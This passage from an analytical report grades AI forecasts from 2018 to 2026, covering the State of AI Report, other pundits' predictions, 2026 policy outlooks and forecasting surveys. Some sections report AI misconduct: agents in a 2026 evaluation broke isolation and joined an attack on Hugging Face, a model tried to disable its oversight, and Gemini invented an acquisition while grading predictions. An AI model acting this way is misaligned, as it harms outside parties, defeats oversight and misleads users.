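Forecasts with and without a number have the same strict hit rate. Those without a number got more partial grades, as expected if vague wording mostly lets the grader avoid marking a miss. But a number is only a crude sign of precision, and the team may have chosen easy thresholds. For example, it forecast that no company's self-driving cars would cover more than 15 million miles in 2019, and the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million.

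So looser wording, issues that were already rising and the joining of events could explain most of the gap in the table of ten. Issue forecasts may still have an advantage, but ten examples are too few to show how large it is.

In 2024 the team predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find customers. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025. The robot maker Figure was valued at $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. In *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*, the team says it had conflated whether the robots would work commercially with whether investors would keep funding the attempt. Its doubts about the product may still prove right, but it misjudged where investors' enthusiasm would go, and predicting that is much closer to forecasting which issues become prominent.

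### Early or wrong

The team attributes its misses to "timing, more than direction." The chip forecast is its main example. In 2018, access to chips was not yet an explicit part of the trade war, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Another example is the 2023 forecast that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which did not come true within the year but did later.

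The team does not mention every example. In 2021 it predicted that Anthropic would publish work good enough to become a "third pole" of research on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). A year later it graded this prediction a miss, but Benaich's 2026 edition describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The scorecard allows a rough check of the diagnosis. For eight of the 23 misses, the reason given for the grade includes the word "yet". Three other misses were also arguably early: the chip forecast, one that the chip-equipment maker ASML would be worth $500 billion, and one that a drug discovered with machine learning would succeed in trials. (By 2026, two drugs from AI-focused companies had reached the last stage of testing, which companies rarely begin without encouraging earlier results.) That makes 11 of the 23 misses early,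 assuming that everything the team expects to happen eventually does. If all 11 counted as hits, the strict hit rate would be 64%.

Timing therefore explains a large share of the misses but probably not most of them. Investment in humanoid robots moved in the opposite direction from the forecast. JAX, a programming tool, was forecast to grow from 1% to 5% of new AI code projects in a year but stayed below 1%.

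Calling a miss "early" is also a weaker defence than it looks, since almost any forecast of change looks better given more time. The team accepts this and says that a one-year deadline should count against early forecasts. Its 2019 forecasts had the longest to come true, about 15 months, because the next edition moved from June to October. They also scored best, at 75%, although there were only six of them.

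Some forecasts needed more time than the grading schedule allowed. Air Street Capital says the 2026 edition came out on 8 October, so the team could not have graded a forecast about the 3 November elections. A Supreme Court ruling on an order signed in December 2025 was also very unlikely by then. In both cases the issue part had time to come true but the outcome part didn't, which is another reason the issue column looks strong. A fair comparison would give each part enough time, for example by grading the election forecast in December.

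Dan Taylor-Watt, who writes about AI and media, drew a similar lesson about timing in *AI predictions 2025 report card* (2025). In February 2024 he wrote that he would be astonished if deepfakes of Taylor Swift and Joe Biden didn't prompt new federal legislation. Ted Cruz introduced a bill that June, and it became law in May 2025. The forecast was right but would have missed a one-year deadline by about three months.

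### What outsiders expected

Benaich's team doesn't attach probabilities to its forecasts, so nobody can tell whether getting 48% of them right is good. That would show great skill if the forecasts were long shots, but not if they were near-certainties. For the 2025 forecasts, Mowshowitz published his own estimates along with those of two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet.

Mowshowitz thought the forecasts were aggressive. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), a newsletter article on the same deck, said that most of them seemed like "matters of course", citing the prediction about retail sales by AI agents as an example. That prediction did not come true. Mowshowitz had estimated its probability at about 25%, GPT-5-Pro at 18% and Sonnet at 8%.

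Across the ten forecasts, GPT-5-Pro's probabilities add up to 3.4 expected hits and Sonnet's to 2.5. The team recorded two. If partials count as failures, the average Brier scores are:

GPT-5-Pro: 0.16  
Sonnet: 0.13  
53% for every forecast, the team's strict hit rate up to then: 0.27  
50% for every forecast: 0.25

A reader who relied on the team's past record would have done slightly worse than someone who always answered 50%, while models that considered only how demanding each forecast was did considerably better. This result depends on ten forecasts and on counting partly correct forecasts as failures. Mowshowitz left the Supreme Court out of his wording of the forecast about Trump's order, so its probability is probably too high for the stricter version that includes it.

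The one hit that all three had thought unlikely was the team's prediction that a major AI lab would return to releasing its best models openly to please the US administration. Mowshowitz gave it a 15% chance, partly because he would count at most five labs as major. The team based the hit on releases by Poolside and Nvidia and a commitment by Reflection, none of which would obviously qualify under his definition.

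### Other people's report cards

Rob Toews, a partner at the venture firm Radical Ventures, publishes ten AI predictions a year in *Forbes*. Radical Ventures' *10 AI Predictions for 2025* (2024) counts six of his ten predictions for 2024 as correct, and Toews's *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (2025) counts five of ten for 2025. His two-year score is 55%, close to the State of AI Report's. Toews also invests in AI companies, so he has a similar interest in the field looking active.

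Wording seems to matter more in his list. Four of his five successful predictions for 2025 were about progress or effort and set no threshold. He predicted that "major progress" would occur on AI that builds better AI, that serious efforts to put data centres in space would take shape, that scaling laws (regular improvements in performance as models get more data and computing power) would appear in fields beyond text, and that the leading labs would shift towards building applications. Most of the failed predictions required something to reach a definite point. He predicted, for example, that robotaxis would win at least 10% of the ride-hailing market in five US cities, and they did so in three.

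The space forecast is more impressive than its wording suggests. Toews says readers were more sceptical of it than of any of the others, but within a year Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos were backing the idea and Google had announced a project to put chips in orbit as early as 2027. It was in effect an issue forecast about what technology companies would pay attention to, made when few people expected it, and it could come true without anyone having a working data centre in space.

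Toews's outcome forecast that "the first real AI safety incident" would occur in 2025 was wrong, but it may have been only a few months early. His definition required an AI system to act on its own goals against its users' intentions, and he found no such case that year. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Benaich reports that some of the agents recognised that this was outside their task and joined the attack anyway.

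Graders can interpret the same event differently. Toews wrote that Trump's December order "bans states from implementing any AI regulations at all." Benaich's team says the same order works through lawsuits and exempts several kinds of state law, including child safety laws. If Toews had graded the team's forecast, he might have given it full marks for the first half.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the generative AI industry, has a higher score. His interest is the opposite, since his reputation gains when the technology disappoints. *25 Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025) listed seventeen high-confidence predictions, and Marcus later counted sixteen of them as correct. His summary gives no count for the other eight predictions. The high-confidence predictions include that AGI would not arrive in 2025 and that no single system would solve more than four of the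 hard tasks he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. These resemble the "nothing unusual" forecasts that Benaich's team tries to avoid, and a no-change forecast would also have got them right.

Other judgements in Marcus's review, such as that GPT-5 was underwhelming, depend on what the reader had hoped for. His view that scaling had reached diminishing returns fits poorly with Benaich's report that models in 2026 came close to the maximum scores on benchmarks intended to last for years.

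Marcus predicted that in 2026 AI would be an election issue in the midterms for the first time. Unlike the data centre forecast, his prediction covered only whether the issue would become prominent, not how it would be settled. In Georgia, candidates for governor and attorney general faced questions in their October debates about links to data centre projects, so Marcus was right on a loose reading. But *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* describes data centres as central to Virginia's 2025 race for governor, so AI had already been an election issue before the midterms.

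Outside graders could reduce the effect of self-interest, but they need checking too. Taylor-Watt asked three AI assistants to grade his sixteen predictions for 2025. Google's Gemini gave him ten out of ten for predicting that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI start-up, citing a $9.5 billion purchase of Synapse AI. When he challenged this, Gemini replied that it had invented the deal. Taylor-Watt gave himself zero for the prediction. His list also included a genuine issue forecast, that discussion of AI would become less polarised, and the four grades for it ranged from three to six out of ten.

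In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks attached dates to his predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050 (Brooks, 2025). Because each event has its own date, his timing can still be wrong, but a slow development does not automatically count as a miss after twelve months.

Benaich's team still gives its nine open forecasts one year to come true. One of them reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI. Marcus predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he complained in his earlier list that people play games with the definition.

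## AI policy outlooks for 2026 compared with the year

Each winter, think tanks, law firms, universities and newsrooms publish outlooks on AI policy for the coming year. They are harder to grade than the State of AI Report's predictions, because most contributors write about what to watch and only occasionally predict what will happen. But the outlooks include both issue forecasts and outcome forecasts, so a grader can check both against the same year.

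Eight outlooks for 2026, from several kinds of publisher, appeared between December 2025 and February 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum published *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions)* in December, the same month that Lynch (2025) collected eight Stanford professors' forecasts in *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026*. In January, Branch and Beller (2026), of the consumer group Public Citizen, published eleven people's forecasts in *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026*. At about the same time, twelve experts contributed to Just Security's *Key Trends that Will Shape Tech Policy in 2026*, and six fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, including McGuire and Duffy, each wrote a section of *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Axios' *Five things to watch on AI policy in 2026* and *2026 Tech Policy Predictions*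 (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), which favours free markets, also appeared in January. The law firm Mintz's *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (2026) appeared on the legal site Mondaq on 9 February, so its lawyers had a few more weeks of news to draw on.

| Outlook | Main issues named | Main outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Privacy Forum | State privacy laws, age checks, chatbots, health and location data, federal limits on state AI laws | None |
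| Lynch | National control over AI, measuring AI's real usefulness | No artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2026 |
| Branch and Beller | State against federal power, chatbots and children, data centres | The AI bubble won't burst; state lawmaking slows a little |
| Axios | AI in the midterms, Trump's AI orders, foreign rules, state laws | Dozens of state laws; litigation between states and the federal government |
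| AEI | Chatbot lawsuits, electricity for data centres, broadband subsidies | More state chatbot laws; some states restrict data centres' access to power |
| McGuire and colleagues | China, enforcement of new rules, the welfare of AI models | AI systems that finish week-long projects; no large binding international agreement |
| Just Security | State against federal power, data centres, chatbots, autonomous hacking, chips | More setbacks for Colorado's AI Act; hacking campaigns run by AI become the norm |
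| Mintz | State against federal power, chip exports | No definitive resolution of the state–federal dispute |

The Future of Privacy Forum's piece forecasts which issues will be prominent, not how they will be settled. Its staff thought it too early to make predictions, "and unwise to pretend otherwise", so they posed five questions, but they ended by calling the role of state versus federal law "likely to be the defining issue of 2026".

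The staff asked whether legislators would keep basing chatbot laws on disclosure or start restricting use, especially by minors. Brennen found that most of the fourteen laws enacted by July built on the California and New York laws of 2025, which require warnings that a chatbot isn't human. The two parties disagreed over age verification and parental supervision, which Republican-backed bills were more likely to require. The staff had identified the choice that legislators would argue about but didn't predict what they would choose.

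### Counting the year's leading issues

An issue counts here as one of the leading issues of 2026 if at least two sources, by people who did not contribute to the eight outlooks, single it out as a focus of lawmaking, litigation or official investigation that year. It must also be narrow enough for people to agree on which bills or cases belong to it, and it must concern how governments regulate AI companies and their products domestically. An outlook gets credit for naming such an issue even if its writers were wrong about how it would be settled.

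The rule excludes congressional hearings and news stories, so it measures the government agenda and provides little information about the media's. Leaving out export controls disadvantages the Council on Foreign Relations, whose fellows wrote largely about China.

Five issues qualify:

- **Chatbots and children.** Brennen's centre at New York University found that companion chatbots were the most active area of state AI regulation. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from a group that speaks for start-ups, also puts chatbots and children at the centre of a session with more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states.
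- **Federal preemption**, meaning federal action that overrides state law. It is the subject of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), and Brennen treats it as the background to the whole state session.
- **Data centres.** Brennen counted 28 state laws by July, and Brookings reported the dozens of blocked or delayed projects mentioned earlier.
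- **Safety rules for frontier models**, the most capable AI systems. Brennen reports a bill that Illinois legislators had passed, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers one of the attempts in Congress.
- **AI agents that break out of tests.** This led to a lawsuit by California and to European inquiries.

Consumer protection is too broad for the list, since Brennen uses the term for laws on subjects from health insurers to pricing. The topic of deepfakes just misses the list. In the Free State Foundation's March figures, there are far more bills on deepfakes than on chatbots, but Brennen mentions only fake intimate images, as one of several topics that both parties took up. Brennen is a source for four of the five issues on the list, so a different analyst's view of the year could change it.

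### What happened to federal preemption

Six of the eight outlooks named preemption, which was easy to foresee. The Senate had voted down a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in July 2025, a second attempt through the annual defence bill had failed, and President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. The forecasts differed mainly on what would happen next.

The order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It exempted state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The attorney general set up the task force in January in a Justice Department memo, which argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

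The task force's main target was Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued to stop it, and in April the Justice Department joined the suit. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon called it illegal to make AI companies put "woke DEI ideology" into their products. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that the two sides then agreed that xAI would ask for an injunction only after the state finished writing its detailed rules, and that the state would not enforce the law against xAI until the court decided on that request.

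The court never got that far. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that mostly requires companies to give notice when they use AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it dropped many of the safety and testing requirements.

Federal agencies still tried to preempt state AI laws. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that the Colorado law the statement singled out was already gone. EPIC told the FTC that it had no power to preempt state law. At the end of November the statement was still a proposal.

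Courts ruled on other state AI laws, but on different grounds. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* tracks xAI's free-speech challenge to Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images. On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it before suing. xAI appealed. A judge had also refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, and by July that case was before a federal appeals court, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

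In Congress, the proposals got narrower as the year went on.

| Date | Proposal | What it would do to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | White House legislative framework | Replace them with a "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| 4 June | Draft Great American AI Act | Restrict state laws on AI development for three years |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Bar new state duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
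| 19 November | Representative Lori Trahan's revised summary of the FRONTIER Act | Override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones standing |

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, were behind both the June draft and the July bill. The June draft also contained federal rules, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists as requirements on transparency, reporting of serious incidents, whistleblower protection and independent checks. A safety group quoted by Roll Call still thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The July bill would stop states from adding new duties for developers on catastrophic risk from frontier models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Her November version would instead let a state keep any law more protective than the federal one.

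The change came after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress starting in January. By 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast summed up the year, there was no federal statute, and no court had ruled on the administration's preemption theory.

### Who was right about preemption

Mintz made the clearest forecast of the result, writing that "a definitive resolution is unlikely in 2026". That is correct unless Congress acts in the last weeks of December. Its lawyers also expected the administration to work through agencies instead of statutes, and preemption language to appear in drafts and executive actions. The FTC statement and the June draft match those expectations well.

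Mintz's forecast is hard to distinguish from a forecast of no change. If "unlikely" meant a 20% chance of resolution, its Brier score is 0.04, slightly worse than the 0 for someone who assumed that the stalemate would continue. The word "definitive" also makes the forecast safer, because a statute passed in October would probably have been in court by December.

Josh Geltzer, a former White House lawyer, made a more informative forecast in Just Security. He expected the debate to move from whether to "preempt something with nothing" to whether to replace state laws with federal rules. His forecast about the terms of the debate came true when Trahan and Obernolte put safety requirements and preemption in the same draft, but he did not say whether such a bill would pass.

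David Rubenstein, a law professor, made the best forecast about Colorado, writing in the same outlook that comprehensive AI laws were losing momentum and that Colorado's was likely to suffer further setbacks. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations listed the Colorado law among the rules that would start to have an effect in 2026, because it was due to start in June. That date was less reliable than it looked, since legislators had already postponed it once, and Rubenstein knew that the governor and attorney general had backed industry's effort to weaken the law. Given this opposition within the state, federal pressure may not have been what ended the law.

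Whether the administration "won" therefore depends on which outcome the forecaster meant. It had not legally overridden any state law, but the statute it disliked most was gone and fewer states were passing AI laws. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted at least one, compared with 39 a year earlier. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode, writing for Branch and Beller, had forecast that smaller states would be deterred in this way, while Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, expected only a handful to slow down.

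The evidence is mixed on whether the threat to broadband money deterred states from passing AI laws. States without a law had an average of $921 million at stake, against $742 million for states that had passed one, as would be expected if the threat had worked. But Brennen calculates that counting California, which was widely expected to act later in the year, among the states with laws reverses the comparison. Republican and Democratic states held back at similar rates, and ten of the 21 states without a law were still in session.

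The State of AI Report's forecast that the Supreme Court would strike down Trump's order has not come true either.

### Other outcomes, and the trouble with marking them

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union predicted that state AI lawmaking would continue "perhaps at a lighter pace". He was right about the number of laws enacted, which was 109 by 1 July, 10% fewer than the 121 of a year earlier. But he seems to have been wrong about bills. Engine counted more than 1,500, compared with 1,208 for all of 2025 in MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, although the two organisations may not count in the same way.

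Axios was right that states would pass dozens of laws and end up in litigation with the federal government. Its prediction that AI would motivate voters "like never before" was less accurate. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, a Lawfare article on the midterms, that AI was rarely the headline issue on the campaign trail.

Two forecasts about the AI bubble, for example, lacked resolution criteria. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University wrote that it would keep inflating without bursting, while Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, in the same article, expected it to pop "sooner rather than later". In the days after the November elections, investors sold off $2.5 trillion of technology shares. Both could still claim to be right, because neither had said how far prices would have to fall, or for how long, to count as a burst.

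The contributors also disagreed about the technology. David Atkinson of Georgetown University expected companies to keep improving on benchmarks without fundamental leaps in reasoning or capabilities, and Stanford's James Landay thought that models were approaching a limit. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expected AI systems that could independently carry out projects that take a person a week. McGuire's forecast was closest, since by the autumn AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether they could handle week-long projects depends on how much human supervision is allowed.

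Duffy's most specific prediction was an issue forecast. She predicted that "model welfare", the idea that AI models might deserve moral consideration, would be to 2026 what AGI was to 2025. The forecast fails under the rule used here because model welfare was not a focus of lawmaking. But she was writing about what leading AI developers would get people to discuss, and her forecast might do better if judged by the number of company announcements or news stories.

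### What nobody had on the list

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

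California sued OpenAI on 16 November (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in a story that Reuters carried, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

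None of the eight outlooks mentions that a company's own test might attack someone else's computers. Just Security came closest, with a piece by Brianna Rosen of Oxford about agents that can carry out intrusions with very little human oversight, under the heading "Losing Control of Autonomous Cyber Operations". She had in mind systems built by governments and other attackers, and one of her main worries was that victims wouldn't know who was responsible, but in this case that was known. Teddy Nemeroff, a former National Security Council official, likewise expected the danger to come from criminals and from states such as Russia, Iran and North Korea.

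Duffy came close to anticipating California's lawsuit. She recalled that an OpenAI model had tried to disable its oversight during safety testing, warned that such edge cases wouldn't stay rare, and asked who is responsible for what an AI system does. The lawsuit is partly an attempt to answer that question. But she expected the lawsuits of 2026 to be about whether AI agents could have legal duties or rights of their own, whereas California sued the company.

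California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This is compatible with more than forty experts failing to foresee it, because a company may know that its test environment is weak, while a policy analyst in January had no way to inspect it. The general risk was foreseeable, and several people named it. But nobody could have forecast the date and victim of the attack that put it on the agenda, which was the sort of focusing event that Birkland describes.

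Deepfakes were a more avoidable omission. MultiState had just reported that they dominated state AI policy in 2025, yet none of the eight outlooks treated them as a subject for state legislators in 2026, when bills on them were again plentiful. The writers may have thought the issue too familiar to include, much as the conservation scanners drop proposals that most participants already know about.

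### Carrying the issues of 2025 forward

A no-change list for 2026 contains only the issues that people already described as dominant in 2025. In *Tech outlooks for 2026*, a February podcast for Brookings, Turner Lee and West (2026) named the effects of generative AI on jobs, the data centre boom and children's safety online. MultiState adds deepfakes, and Geltzer called preemption the central AI policy debate in Congress in 2025. Three of these five issues were also leading issues of 2026.

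| | Preemption | Chatbots and children | Data centres | Frontier model rules | Agents that break out of tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and Beller | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| Axios | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| AEI | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Just Security | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| **No-change list** | yes | yes | yes | no | no | **3** |
| Future of Privacy Forum | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
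| Mintz | yes | no | no | yes | no | 2 |
| Lynch | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| McGuire and colleagues | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |

Only Branch and Beller's outlook beats the no-change list, and the eight outlooks average 2.1. Their eleven contributors also raised copyright, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and the falling cost of models, so they had many more chances to be right than a list of five. The credits for frontier model rules are also generous, since the three outlooks that received them mention the subject only in passing. Without those credits, no outlook beats the no-change list. However, a grader who accepted Rosen's warning about autonomous agents would give Just Security a fourth point.

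A no-change list compiled by someone else could have scored higher or lower. It could reasonably have included frontier model laws, which California and New York had both enacted in 2025, and that would have made the score four. Turner Lee and West were looking back from February, when they already knew what people were talking about in the new year. The Stanford and Council on Foreign Relations scores mainly reflect what their contributors chose to write about, which was mostly not domestic regulation.

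A no-change forecast of outcomes would have put the AI laws enacted by 1 July at 121 and the data centre laws at 27. The actual figures were 109 and 28, and few people could have done much better. For companion chatbots, the forecast would also have been off by 12, but from a base of only two states.

AEI came closest on chatbot laws, forecasting that lawsuits over harm to chatbot users would lead more states to pass laws like California's. The Future of Privacy Forum had noted in December that legislators in several states had already filed chatbot bills for the new session. Neither gave a number, so a chatbot company reading both in January would have expected more state laws without knowing whether to prepare for three or fourteen.

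## Forecasting surveys and prediction markets

Few of the people who wrote outlooks for 2026 attached numbers to their forecasts, but surveys and prediction markets require them. Survey organisers collect a figure or a probability from each participant and usually report the median. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 26 cents on the dollar implies a 26% chance. Polymarket's traders use real money and Manifold's mostly use play money, while Metaculus and Good Judgment Open pool people's forecasts without trading.

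Most questions on these sites are about outcomes, since the result of a vote is easier to verify than the amount of attention an issue receives. But in one survey, the same people answered questions about both outcomes and attention at the same time, which makes it the most direct comparison available.

### 421 forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 to forecast the state of AI on 31 December 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the eleven questions. Five were about scores on AI benchmarks, four about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, and one about revenue. The last was about salience, measured as the percentage of Americans who would tell Gallup that the advancement of computers or technology was the country's most important problem.

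The 421 respondents were inclined to think that AI matters a great deal. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends and helped write up the results, reports that 73% of respondents claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

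| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
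| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology | 0.38% to 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting figure for salience depends on which months of 2024 go into the average. It is also less exact than it looks, because Gallup publishes whole percentages and prints an asterisk for anything below 0.5%. If an average of 0.625% came from one month at 1% and three asterisks counted as 0.5% each, the true share was probably lower.

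### Why the ranking depends on the scale

The salience forecast had the largest error of the seven when measured as a ratio. Its median of 2% was 3.2 times the result, while the revenue forecast was off by a factor of 1.9 and the FrontierMath forecast by 1.02. In percentage points, the salience forecast was one of the most accurate, off by 1.4 points compared with 20 for Cybench.

| Question | Off by a factor of | Off by (percentage points) | Odds off by a factor of | Error as a multiple of the no-change error |
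|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.03 | – | – | 0.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.09 | 7.1 | 1.7 | 0.27 |
| Cybench | 1.32 | 20 | 2.8 | 0.43 |
| OSWorld | 1.21 | 12.6 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath | 1.02 | 0.7 | 1.03 | 0.02 |
| Revenue | 1.9 | – | – | 0.56 |
| Salience | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 5.6 to 7.9 |

Ratios magnify errors when percentages are close to zero, and they change if we compare the shares left over instead. The forecasters in effect predicted that 98% of Americans would not name technology, and 99.4% did not, so by that measure they were off by a factor of only 1.01. For Cybench, they expected models to leave 38% of the tasks unsolved, but the best model left 18%, so they were off by a factor of 2.1.

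Odds avoid this problem. The odds of something are its share divided by the share of its opposite, so the Cybench forecast of 62% gives odds of 62 ÷ 38 = 1.63, and the result of 82% gives 82 ÷ 18 = 4.56. These odds differ by a factor of 2.8 whether we count solved or unsolved tasks. On this scale, the salience and Cybench forecasts were about equally bad.

Percentage points are probably the better measure of error for someone deciding what to do. A campaign manager who expected 2% of voters to name technology would have planned much the same way if they had expected 0.6%, because either way the issue was far behind the cost of living. A security team that expected AI to solve 62% of professional hacking tasks had more reason to regret its error.

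A forecast of no change in salience would have missed by about 0.2 points, so the survey's error was between 5.6 and 7.9 times as large, depending on the starting figure. A no-change forecast would have done much worse on the benchmarks, missing by 47 points on Cybench and 39 on FrontierMath.

Part of this contrast arises because the benchmark questions asked for the best score achieved so far, which can't fall, whereas a share in a poll can move either way. A forecast of no change is therefore the lowest possible answer on a benchmark but a reasonable central guess for a poll. Extending the recent trend would be a fairer baseline for the benchmarks and would have been harder to beat. Epoch AI thinks forecasters were too low on Cybench partly because they didn't extend the trend.

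Sorting the answers into ranges changes the comparison again, because the no-change forecast and the survey's median then each miss by one range. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* used the survey's salience question with seven ranges. The result fell in the range from 0.51% to 1%, the no-change forecast in 0.21% to 0.5%, and the survey's median in 1.01% to 2%. Traders had given the correct range an 18% chance, slightly more than the 14% that an even spread would imply.

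### Why they overestimated worry and underestimated revenue

Epoch AI suspects that many people chose a round number such as 1% or 2%, thinking that concern would grow but stay small. A few answered above 5% because they expected job losses or safety fears to alarm the public. Epoch AI compares the result to economists' common complaint that technologists overestimate the importance of their own technology.

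That doesn't explain why the same people underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' combined figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the later figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

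AI revenue and use grew much faster, and public concern much more slowly, than enthusiasts expected. A forecaster who had predicted the revenue growth and inferred a matching rise in concern would have been even further off on salience. However, the Gallup question measures only the public's agenda. State legislators considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, so the same respondents might have looked more accurate if AI Digest had asked them about bills.

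The risk levels show that outcome forecasts can also be hard to settle. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy (a model's ability to act and adapt without human help), and 30% for a rise from medium to high on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But OpenAI had rewritten its framework in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues said in May that the third question would resolve as ambiguous. Without that question, the average is 0.14. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework, so nobody could score the persuasion forecast.

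### How much of the benchmark success was luck

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact, but it combines answers given before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI reported a score of about 24% for o3, against a previous best of 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement, for a date a year away, was already below that score, so people who answered before o3 were off by at least 17 points. They were 138 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey.

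Metaculus users answered the same questions later in the year, with more information, and did not clearly do better. Their estimates in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* were 59.8% for FrontierMath, 19 points too high, and 90.2% for SWE-bench Verified, 9 points too high. Metaculus users were closer than the original survey on Cybench (73.9%), OSWorld (72%) and revenue ($20.6 billion). Year-ahead benchmark forecasts seem to be off by 10 or 20 points quite often, so an error of 0.7 points is more likely due to luck than skill.

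AI Futures Project also graded *AI 2027*, the scenario of rapid AI progress it published in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the scenario's measurable quantities advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best SWE-bench Verified score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The 65% figure depends on averaging within categories first. The fifteen individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which are higher mostly because seven of the predictions are about computing power, where growth was close to the forecast.

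Experts on another panel erred in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Participants forecast the longest "time horizon" that any model would reach by the end of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes with a given success rate, here 80%.

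| | Hours |
|---|---|
| Record when the survey opened | 1.5 |
| Public's median forecast for the end of 2026 | 3 |
| Experts' median | 3.4 |
| Superforecasters' median | 3.5 |
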